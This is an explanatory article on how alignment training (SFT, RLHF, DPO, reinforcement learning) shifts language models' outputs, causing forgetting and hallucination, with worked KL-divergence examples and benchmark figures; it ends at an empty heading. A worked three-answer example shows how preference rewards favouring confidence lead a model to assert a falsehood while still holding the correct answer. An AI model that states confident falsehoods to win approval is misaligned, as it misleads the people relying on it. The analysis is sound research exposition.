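# Catastrophic Forgetting and Hallucination as Side Effects of Aligning Language Models

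## What does alignment training change in a language model?

Alignment training is further training that turns a language model from a program that continues text into an assistant that answers the way its developers want. It changes the probabilities of the model's possible responses, and that change can have two side effects. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of abilities or knowledge that a model had before it trained on something new. Hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

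### Pretraining and the output distribution

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. The model therefore assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt, and this set of probabilities is its output distribution.

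Before alignment training comes pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) over a very large body of text, mostly from the web, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but unreliable as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with another question, "What is the capital of Germany?" Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, and Tülu 3 405B, a model with alignment training, were both given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both name George W. Bush, but the base model runs on into senators, executive orders and a treaty on plant breeding, while Tülu gives his dates in office and stops.

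### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on a much narrower set of text made up of written example responses. Developers usually calculate the loss only on the response tokens, not the prompt tokens, so that the model learns to answer users without learning to imitate them.

Preference training needs only judgements of which of two or more responses is better, and these are often easier to collect than well-written answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person chooses response A over response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Then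 the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring responses.

OpenAI's InstructGPT made this sequence standard in 2022, with roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Recipes have grown since, as Lambert recounts. Tülu 3, from late 2024, used about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. By 2026 several developers were training ten or so specialist models and then using all of them to teach a single final model. The order and mixture vary a lot, but at any of these stages, making some responses more probable makes others less probable, because probabilities sum to one.

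### Measuring the change

The usual measure of how far a training stage has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over responses y,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

The KL divergence between two models' response distributions, P and Q, is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so in practice a program samples responses from P and averages the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for them.

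Swapping P and Q changes the result. Let π be the model being trained and ref the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. Forward KL, KL(ref ‖ π), is large when the trained model gives too little probability to responses that the reference model often produces. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ ref), is large when the trained model often produces responses that the reference model rarely produces. Reverse KL changes little if the trained model just stops producing some responses. Forward KL is usually called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", as in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). These labels are only a rough guide, because *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites work in which coverage depended mainly on the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities.

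Alignment training involves both directions of KL divergence. Lambert shows that SFT amounts to minimising the forward KL from the distribution that produced the written examples to the model. RLHF amounts to minimising the reverse KL from the model to a target distribution, which can be derived with a little algebra.

### The RLHF objective and its optimum

RLHF looks for the model that maximises

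J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ ref),

averaged over the training prompts x. E is the average over responses y that π itself produces, and β is a positive number that the developers choose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why the penalty is there: it keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the output from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. The collapse is a real risk. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, describe a model that training pushes away from toxic text, with no penalty, until it produces one nonsensical sequence that is at least not toxic.

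Theorem 1 of the same paper identifies the best possible π. Define a distribution

opt(y | x) = ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Now write out the reverse KL from π to this distribution for a given prompt:

KL(π ‖ opt) = E[ log π(y | x) − log ref(y | x) − r(x, y) / β ] + log Z(x) = log Z(x) − J(π) / β.

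Z(x) does not depend on π, so raising J lowers the divergence from opt. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π = opt.

The optimum is the reference distribution with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this a tilt. A response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward. Language models usually give every token some probability, but a long response can be so improbable that training will in practice never sample it.

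### A prompt with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: a correct and terse one, a confident and false one, and "I don't know". Suppose too that the raters like confidence. (Lambert warns that real preference data can give confidence more weight than accuracy, so the rewards below are not far-fetched.)

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 2 |
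|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and terse | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Confident and false | 1 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At β = 0.5, the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. Multiplying the reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by these gives 0.5, 2.22 and 0.03, and dividing by the total, 2.74, gives the column in the table. The average reward rises from 0.10 to 0.80, and the KL from the reference model is 0.59 nats. Always giving the false answer would earn the full reward of 1, but the KL would be 1.20 nats, so J would be 0.40, compared with 0.50 at the optimum. At β = 2, the same rewards change the model much less, with a KL of 0.06 nats and an average reward of 0.33.

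The reward determines the direction of the change, and β, the weight on the KL penalty, determines its size. If the correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the false one 0, then at β = 0.5 the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.92, with a KL divergence of 0.43 nats from the original model. Rewarding the false answer instead gives a divergence of the same order, so KL divergence doesn't show whether a model has become more or less truthful.

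At β = 0.5, the probability of "I don't know" falls from 0.20 to 0.01, so the model has almost stopped giving that answer. The answer contributes only about −0.03 nats to the reverse KL divergence, which the RLHF penalty uses. It contributes 0.60 nats to the forward KL divergence, the largest term in a total of 0.81. A developer who watches only the usual penalty could easily miss the drop.

### Direct preference optimization

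Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. The idea is to run the formula backwards. Take logarithms of the optimum and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log( opt(y | x) / ref(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x).

Z(x) is far too expensive to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. What is left expresses the chance of a human choice in terms of language models alone. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss to minimise is

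loss = −log σ( β × log( π(w | x) / ref(w | x) ) − β × log( π(l | x) / ref(l | x) ) ).

In the three-answer example, a reward gap of 1 means that raters choose the false answer over the correct one 73% of the time, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Over many comparisons, DPO's average loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals 1. At β = 0.5, this requires the log-odds between the two answers to shift by 2, the same amount as under RLHF. If the comparisons cover all three answers, DPO ends at the same probabilities as RLHF, 0.18, 0.81 and 0.01.

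That holds for a model that can set every probability separately. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) confirms that RLHF and DPO can both recover the true optimum under ideal conditions, and analyses the gap that opens when the models cannot express the right reward or the right distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which answers A, B and C have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a toy model has a single weight that can raise the probability of A only by lowering that of B. If most comparisons are between A and C, DPO makes A more likely and B, the best answer, less likely, and the average reward falls below where it started. This happens even with unlimited, error-free preference data. Real models have many more weights, but still far fewer than there are possible responses.

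Even at the exact optimum, the preferred answer is not always the more probable one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that the optimum shifts the reference model's log-odds between two answers by the reward difference divided by β. If the reference model favours the other answer strongly enough, this shift is too small to reverse the order. In the β = 2 column above, the log-odds of the false answer against the correct one start at −0.51 and move by only 0.50, so the correct answer stays more probable even though the false one is preferred. The same effect could keep a false answer more probable in another case. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the reference model is good enough. That seems too strong as a claim about the optimum, since they grant that RLHF can leave the pair in the same wrong order.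 Their conclusion is still a fair warning that a falling DPO loss does not prove that the preferred answer is now the more probable one.

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so halving both leaves it unchanged. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities tend to fall, with the rejected response's falling faster, and that researchers suspect the freed probability goes to responses that no training example covers. How much this matters is not well known.

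### Wanted and unwanted changes

Alignment training is meant to change a model's output distribution, so this movement is not a fault in itself. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should be able to recognise the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers. If the model learned to recognise the better answer but its output distribution stayed the same, it would produce the misconception as often as before. Whether a KL of 0.59 nats is good or bad depends on which responses became more or less likely.

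Forgetting occurs when training changes a model's answers to prompts it was not meant to affect. The theoretical optimum avoids this because it is a separate formula for each prompt, and where every answer has the same reward, the exponentials cancel and leave the reference distribution unchanged. But a real model computes its answers to all prompts with the same weights, so an update that raises the probability of one answer to one prompt also shifts the answers to others, including prompts that appear nowhere in the training data. The RLHF objective averages over training prompts only, so its KL penalty does not directly cover the rest. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) study how particular training examples influence predictions for other examples.

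Forgetting is starkest in very small models. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with 2 million weights on addition, then on reversing digits, then on sorting them, then on addition modulo 1000. With standard training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. Forgetting also depends on spare capacity. A model with 6 million weights that had already trained on 100 billion tokens could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, because it lacked the capacity for both.

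Marek and colleagues define forgetting as any change in the model's outputs on earlier data, whereas *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, reserves the term for a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks. The second definition suits alignment better, because an aligned model is supposed to phrase things differently. A related term, the alignment tax, is the drop in performance on other tasks that alignment training causes. InstructGPT was the first widely known case. The tax is measured by test scores, which can fall without any loss of knowledge, for instance when a model's new answer format does not match the one the test expects.

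Forgetting can lead to hallucination, but hallucination can also happen without it. When training damages a model's knowledge of a fact, the model may produce something false instead. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that fine-tuning strengthens certain kinds of hallucination because training on one example also changes the model's responses to others. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that a model's tendency to hallucinate correlates linearly with how much it learns from examples containing facts new to it.

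In the three-answer example, by contrast, the model retains the correct answer, with a probability of 0.18 at β = 0.5, and states the falsehood because the reward favoured it. SFT can also cause hallucination without forgetting. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) proposes that a model can lower its loss on questions it cannot answer by learning what kind of response such questions get, in effect a blind guess, and that it then responds the same way to other unfamiliar questions. If the training examples answered such questions confidently, the model's guesses will tend to be confident too, even about facts it never learned.

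## How much ability do models lose when they are aligned?

### InstructGPT's regressions

InstructGPT is still the standard example of an alignment tax. OpenAI made it by training GPT-3, its 2020 base model, with SFT and RLHF on prompts like those its customers send. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also reports results on public benchmarks that the training did not target, and RLHF left the model clearly worse than GPT-3 on four of them. SQuADv2 tests question answering about a paragraph, including questions the paragraph does not answer. DROP requires counting or arithmetic with details from a paragraph. HellaSwag requires picking the one plausible continuation of a scene from four. The fourth test is translation from French to English. The scores below are for the 175-billion-weight models, prompted with a few worked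 examples ("few-shot" prompting).

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | SFT and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 |

F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, and BLEU does something similar for translations. The SFT column comes from a separate model that trained for longer than the one RLHF started from, so the columns are not quite successive stages. RLHF lowered all four scores more without worked examples ("zero-shot" prompting) than with them ("few-shot"), and the zero-shot DROP score more than halved, from 27.5 to 13.1. Other scores held or rose. Few-shot accuracy rose from 61.4% to 71.1% at judging whether a statement follows from a passage, and stayed at 94.4% at classifying the sentiment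 of film reviews.

Ouyang and colleagues were concerned that these losses give people a reason to prefer an unaligned model that does better on the tasks they need. Their released method recovered most of the few-shot losses by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. It is less clear how much the lost points mattered to users. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, and raters preferred the final model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

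Some of the drop may also come from how the tests score answers. F1 and BLEU penalise a correct answer that is longer than the reference or worded differently, and a model that has learned to talk to customers may well write such answers. Scores fell by about 3 points on HellaSwag, where the model only picks an ending, and by 18 on SQuADv2. The scores alone can't show whether the model understands the text less well or just writes wordier answers.

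### Large and small models

Anthropic published a much more encouraging result a month later. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models of several sizes, up to 52 billion weights, and tested them on seven benchmarks. The small models scored worse after RLHF, a decline the paper calls "severe." The models with 13 and 52 billion weights did better than their base models with zero-shot prompts and about the same with few-shot prompts. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, on which the large models did not improve. RLHF also raised the programming scores of models that had already trained on code. Bai and colleagues' answer to whether alignment compromises the ability of large models is "an almost-categorical no." Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language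 Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already found that milder interventions did not harm large models.

Worked examples in a prompt show a base model what the task is. If RLHF helps only when the prompt has none, it has probably made the model easier to use without making it more able.

Larger InstructGPT models still lost ability, though. With few-shot prompts, RLHF lowered SQuADv2 scores by 10.8 points at 1.3 billion weights, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion. The largest model lost the most on each of the four tests above, both in points and as a share of its starting score. The choice of tests doesn't explain the disagreement, since both studies used HellaSwag and its scores moved in opposite directions. The training methods differ in several ways (OpenAI ran SFT on human demonstrations first, Anthropic did not), and neither study isolates the cause. Bai and colleagues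 suspect that large pretrained models are less prone to forgetting, and they warn against drawing conclusions about large models from small ones.

### Safety training of reasoning models

The largest recent losses come from experiments on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied SFT to s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, making five passes through 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They tried two datasets: SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning before the response, and DirectRefusal, whose examples all contain the same short thought followed by a refusal.

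| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

All figures are percentages. AIME and MATH500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered reasoning scores by 7 points on average. The fall on AIME from 40.0 to 30.0 calls for some caution because it amounts to only three of the test's 30 problems. The 43-point fall on MATH500 is stronger evidence of lost ability, since that test has 500 problems.

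Huang and colleagues call this a trade-off between safety and reasoning that seems unavoidable when the two are trained one after the other, but their results for two other models make it risky to generalise. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek reasoning model's GPQA score by only 1.01 points, or two questions, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. They conjecture that the loss was small because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, so the text resembled what the model already produced. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on GPQA after training on SafeChain, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. This is hard to call a trade-off, since the model lost accuracy without becoming safer. The content of the training data seems to matter at least as much as the aim of making the model safer.

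The recipe is also harsher than what developers do. It contains no ordinary questions, and a model that sees the same short thought thousands of times may just learn to stop thinking early. That explanation is uncertain too, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning ability. The SafeChain paper had reported gains on some reasoning benchmarks.

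### Developers' own before-and-after figures

Reports from developers show much smaller losses, and often none. The Korean company Naver trained its reasoning model first on problems with checkable answers and then with RLHF. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes "a slight degradation" in reasoning after the second step, despite a fairly strong KL penalty (β = 0.1), but gives no figure. To fix this, Naver put both kinds of training into every batch.

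Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives before-and-after scores for a model with 32 billion weights. The model goes through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then SFT that adds a mode without long reasoning, then general reinforcement learning for following instructions, pleasing users and using tools. Over the last two stages, its AIME 2024 score falls from 83.8 to 81.4 and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, falls from 68.4 to 65.7. General knowledge barely changes (91.4 to 90.9 on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test across many subjects). Instruction following rises from 73.0 to 85.0 and tool use from 63.3 to 85.5. Most of the AIME loss comes during the SFT stage. The developers accepted this trade-off, which looks reasonable for a general assistant.

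Some reports show only gains. The Allen Institute for AI trained the reasoning version of its open model with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports "consistent gains across all three stages". In *EngGPT2* (2026), the preference stage raises scores from 50.7 to 57.3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 53 to 70 on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics test. The developers chose these two scores and one other to illustrate progress, so they are weak evidence that nothing else got worse. Still, a 17-point gain in mathematics from the preference stage is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment always reduces ability.

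*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) is closer to a controlled measurement. It uses preference pairs to teach models updated facts, and compares average scores on six general benchmarks just before and just after the preference stage. The changes were small. The average rose by 0.2 points for a Qwen3 model, and fell by 1.3 for a Llama model and 2.1 for a Gemma 4 model.

### What an average hides

Almost every figure so far is a difference between two averages. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) likewise defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in average reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance did not drop. An average is fine as a summary, but it can rise while a model forgets things. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before training and 72 afterwards. It may have lost 8 of the original 70 and gained 10 others. The safety tax would be zero, even though a user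 who relied on one of those 8 answers is worse off.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted such changes question by question. They compared nearly 30 models with the versions from which each had been trained, on 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks. Guessing complicates the count, because a lucky guess before training and an unlucky one after it look like forgetting. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there should then be one lucky one, so if accuracy before training is a, the share of lucky answers is (1 − a)/(k − 1). Multiplying by the share of wrong answers after training, 1 − b, gives the losses to expect from guessing alone:

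chance losses = (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (k − 1).

With four options, the example above gives 0.30 × 0.28 / 3 = 0.028, which reduces the loss from 8 questions to 5.2. The formula for chance gains is the same, so the gain falls from 10 questions to 7.2, and the net change is still 2.

The table shows some of the corrected results, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Weights | Lost | Gained |
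|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model, QwQ | 32 billion | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Light reasoning training, s1.1 | 32 billion | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Code reasoning, Nemotron | 7 billion | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Mathematics, OpenMath2 | 8 billion | 28.8 | 4.2 |
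| Distributed reinforcement learning, INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Instruction tuning, which here means all the training that turns a base model into its released assistant version, looks almost neutral on average. The Llama model has a net gain of 0.6 points, but more than a fifth of its answers change. The gains are concentrated in mathematics (19.3 points for Llama) and the losses in a category that Harmon and colleagues call Culture (25.3 points), which consists of only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. In the liberal arts, a much broader group of subjects, Llama loses 7.6 points and gains 9.8.

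The correction for guessing probably doesn't remove all the noise. The tests draw each answer at random from the model's output distribution, so a model that is unsure will change some answers between two runs even with no training in between. If it gets every question right 70% of the time, 21% of its answers will go from right to wrong on a second run, and with four options the correction removes only 3 of those 21 points. Harmon and colleagues suspect that INTELLECT-2, a strong model, was hardly changed by its training, yet it still shows losses of 1.3 points. That is a rough estimate of the loss that noise alone produces in a strong model, and the figure is presumably higher for weaker ones.

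### Lost ability or changed behaviour?

A model can answer a benchmark question wrongly without having lost the knowledge being tested. Harmon and colleagues read individual responses and found code models that put their answers inside Python programs, where the scoring software missed them. Others gave the numerical value of an option when the test required its letter. Models that had trained further on code appeared to forget a great deal under a chat-style prompt, but much less when the prompt contained worked examples. Gains can also be misleading. On MMLU, the base models had to answer directly, while the assistant versions could reason step by step first, so some of the improvement in mathematics may come from the extra reasoning.

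*Style-Debiased DPO* reports that Gemma 4's chat model scored 29.0% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, when the test left out the markers that normally surround a user's message. After further training on plain text, the same model scored 52.8%. The training raised the score by making the model behave like an ordinary text predictor again, as the test required, rather than by teaching it much. The comparison above therefore starts from the model just before the preference stage rather than the original one.

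Refusals are another source of confusion. An accuracy score treats a refusal to answer a mathematics problem exactly like a failed attempt, so the DirectRefusal result could include some of both. Length matters too. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, used 519 examples to teach a model a plainer, shorter style, and the median response shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152. The model also became about 22 percentage points less likely to include standard risk warnings when it discussed investments. But when Han assigned both versions the same length, the gap fell to between 3 and 5 points for responses of 400 characters or more, and disappeared at 200 or fewer. Most of the missing warnings were missing because the answers were short. (Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced which responses in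 this part of the study, so the figures are provisional.)

In the same study, Han kept the prompts and training recipe fixed and changed only the example responses. The model was tested on ambiguous questions about social groups, where it should have said that it could not tell. After training on the restyled responses, it answered these questions 0.8 points more often than before. After training on the original, longer responses, it answered them 1.5 points less often. These shifts are small, but they show that the form of the training text can change how readily a model answers.

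### Size, data and training stage

Larger models seem to lose less ability, though not reliably. They usually lose less in the recent comparisons, where the share of lost answers fell from 8.5% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5 and from 13.0% to 8.4% for its coding version as size rose from 3 to 32 billion weights. Some of that drop could be noise, since larger models tend to answer with higher confidence and so fewer of their answers change by chance. InstructGPT is contrary evidence, as is a study by Luo and colleagues, cited by Harmon and colleagues, in which forgetting got worse with size between 1 and 7 billion weights.

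The training data makes a bigger difference. OpenMath2, which was trained on mathematics alone, lost the ability to answer more than half of the questions that its starting model could answer without guessing. OpenThinker3, a model of similar size trained on a broader mixture, lost correct answers on 8.4% of all questions and gained them on 9.7%. The number of examples is a poor guide to how much a model loses. Training an ordinary assistant on about 1,000 worked solutions produced s1.1-32B, with a loss of 3.9%. Training that model on 1,000 curt refusals then lowered its reasoning average by 31 points. These two figures come from different tests and aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for the tests alone to explain.

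The training objective matters even when the preferred responses are the same. The Olmo 3 developers found that further SFT on only the preferred responses in their preference data lowered scores, while DPO on the full pairs raised them. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares SFT and DPO problem by problem on formal reasoning. At 4 billion weights, both models solved 7,213 problems, the DPO model solved 25 that the SFT model never solved, and it missed 8 that the SFT model did solve. At 27 billion weights, the DPO model solved 7 that the SFT model never solved and missed none that it did. The models were trained for this task, so these results are weak evidence about unrelated abilities, but they show that preference training can add reliability on the task it targets with almost no loss there.

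The measured loss also depends on when the model is tested, because later training can reverse a serious loss that appears after SFT. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) trains small models to reason by writing programs. SFT on the new format lowered the score of a model with 4 billion weights from 62.9% to 48.1% on mathematics tests. Reinforcement learning then raised it by 29.9 points, well above its original level.

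Developers can also begin alignment during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds text about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data, then applies the usual later stages. The resulting models scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across general benchmarks, but their factual knowledge and instruction following were largely unchanged. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat with different random seeds, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the drop was ordinary variation between runs.

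## Does distance from the original model predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose a single measurement to predict forgetting, the forward KL divergence between the reference model and the trained model, KL(ref ‖ π), averaged over prompts from the new task. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it without testing the model on old tasks, since nobody can list everything a language model could do before the new training.

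Shenfeld and colleagues also use distance from the original model to explain why reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than SFT. A task usually has many solutions, and in their account reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. SFT can reach a solution near or far from it, depending on who wrote the examples.

### The experiments behind the claim

In their main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Alibaba. Each copy was trained on one of three new tasks: solving mathematics problems, answering chemistry questions or using software tools. They trained some copies with SFT. For mathematics and chemistry, they generated the example responses with stronger models (DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o) and kept only those with the right final answer. They trained other copies with GRPO, a reinforcement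 learning algorithm that draws a group of responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. They scored each response 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise, and used no KL penalty.

Six unrelated benchmarks measured forgetting. Two of them, HellaSwag and MMLU, appeared in the previous section. The others were TruthfulQA (answering questions that invite common misconceptions), IFEval (following explicit instructions about form), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and HumanEval (writing short programs).

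A model that learns little will usually also forget little, so comparing one SFT run with one reinforcement learning run wouldn't show which method forgets more. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and, for each method, plotted the best old-task score at each level of new-task accuracy. The curve was almost flat for reinforcement learning but sloped down for SFT, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss on old tasks. SFT on the chemistry questions gave the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

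Training language models hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so the search for a predictor used a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of an 8, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many output distributions earn a perfect score, as is true of most requests to a language model. The network first learned this task together with FashionMNIST, in which it classifies small pictures of clothing. It then trained further on parity alone, and forgetting was measured as the drop in its accuracy on clothing. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled even digits either 0 or 4 and odd digits either 1 or 5. The reinforcement learning version rewarded any answer with the right parity.

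When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL, the SFT and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reverse KL predicted forgetting nearly as well (0.93). The size of the change in the network's weights was a much worse predictor (0.34 to 0.58, depending on the measure), as was the change in its internal activations (0.52 to 0.55). In the language models, the fit with forward KL had an R² of 0.71. They attribute the remaining variation to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. That may be right, but other causes could also explain much of it.

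A correlation can't establish that KL itself matters, so they also experimented with changing the training labels. For each picture, they computed "oracle" labels, which always have the right parity and otherwise differ as little as possible from the network's original outputs. A network trained by SFT on these labels forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself. In this toy experiment, reinforcement learning gives no special protection against forgetting, and SFT does as well or better if its examples are close to what the model already outputs.

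### Why training on a model's own answers keeps it close

Suppose the prompt is "Name a prime number between 20 and 30." The correct answers are 23 and 29. The reference model outputs 23 half of the time, 29 only 5% of the time, and a wrong answer, such as 27, the remaining 45% of the time.

Reinforcement learning begins by sampling answers from the model. In 100 draws, the model gives 23 about 50 times and 29 about 5 times. Both are correct and earn the reward, so training makes them more probable and the wrong answers less probable. The next draws come from the updated model, so they are again mostly 23. Nothing in this process introduces an answer the model doesn't already give. If each round only drops the wrong answers and rescales the rest, 23 remains ten times as probable as 29.

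SFT trains a model on text it did not generate. If the answer in every example is 29, the loss keeps falling as the model's probability of 29 rises, however unlikely 29 was at the start. The table compares three models that all reach 99% accuracy.

| Answer | Reference model | Own answers, rescaled | SFT on 23 | SFT on 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 29 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
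| Wrong | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 3.52 |

These models score the same on an accuracy test, but the one trained on 29 has moved more than twice as far from the original model. Real SFT usually resembles the last column, because a mathematics problem has a vast number of correct worked solutions and the model would rarely have written one the way another author did.

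Rescaling isn't just one way of staying close. Let S be the set of correct answers, and let q be any distribution that gives only correct answers. Then

KL(q ‖ ref) = KL(q ‖ ref restricted to S) − log ref(S),

where "ref restricted to S" is the reference distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled. The last term doesn't depend on q, so the divergence is smallest when q equals that rescaled distribution. Here the minimum is −log 0.55, or 0.60 nats. (This is reverse KL. Forward KL is infinite once the wrong answers have a probability of exactly zero, which is why the table stops at 99%.)

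Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to this closest solution, under conditions that real training doesn't meet. The model has to refit its own correct answers almost completely before drawing new ones, and the set of distributions it can express must have a shape that neural networks generally lack. With ordinary small steps, 23 gains probability faster than 29 just because the model draws it ten times as often, so a real run might end nearer to the "SFT on 23" column. The KL there is only slightly larger, so the argument still holds.

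Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in making bad answers less likely, which could explain the difference in forgetting. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues tested an algorithm that samples from the current model but trains only on correct answers, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains on a fixed set of correct and incorrect responses. The first behaved like GRPO and SimPO behaved like SFT, both in forgetting and in KL. This suggests that the difference comes from the source of the responses.

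### How well the prediction holds elsewhere

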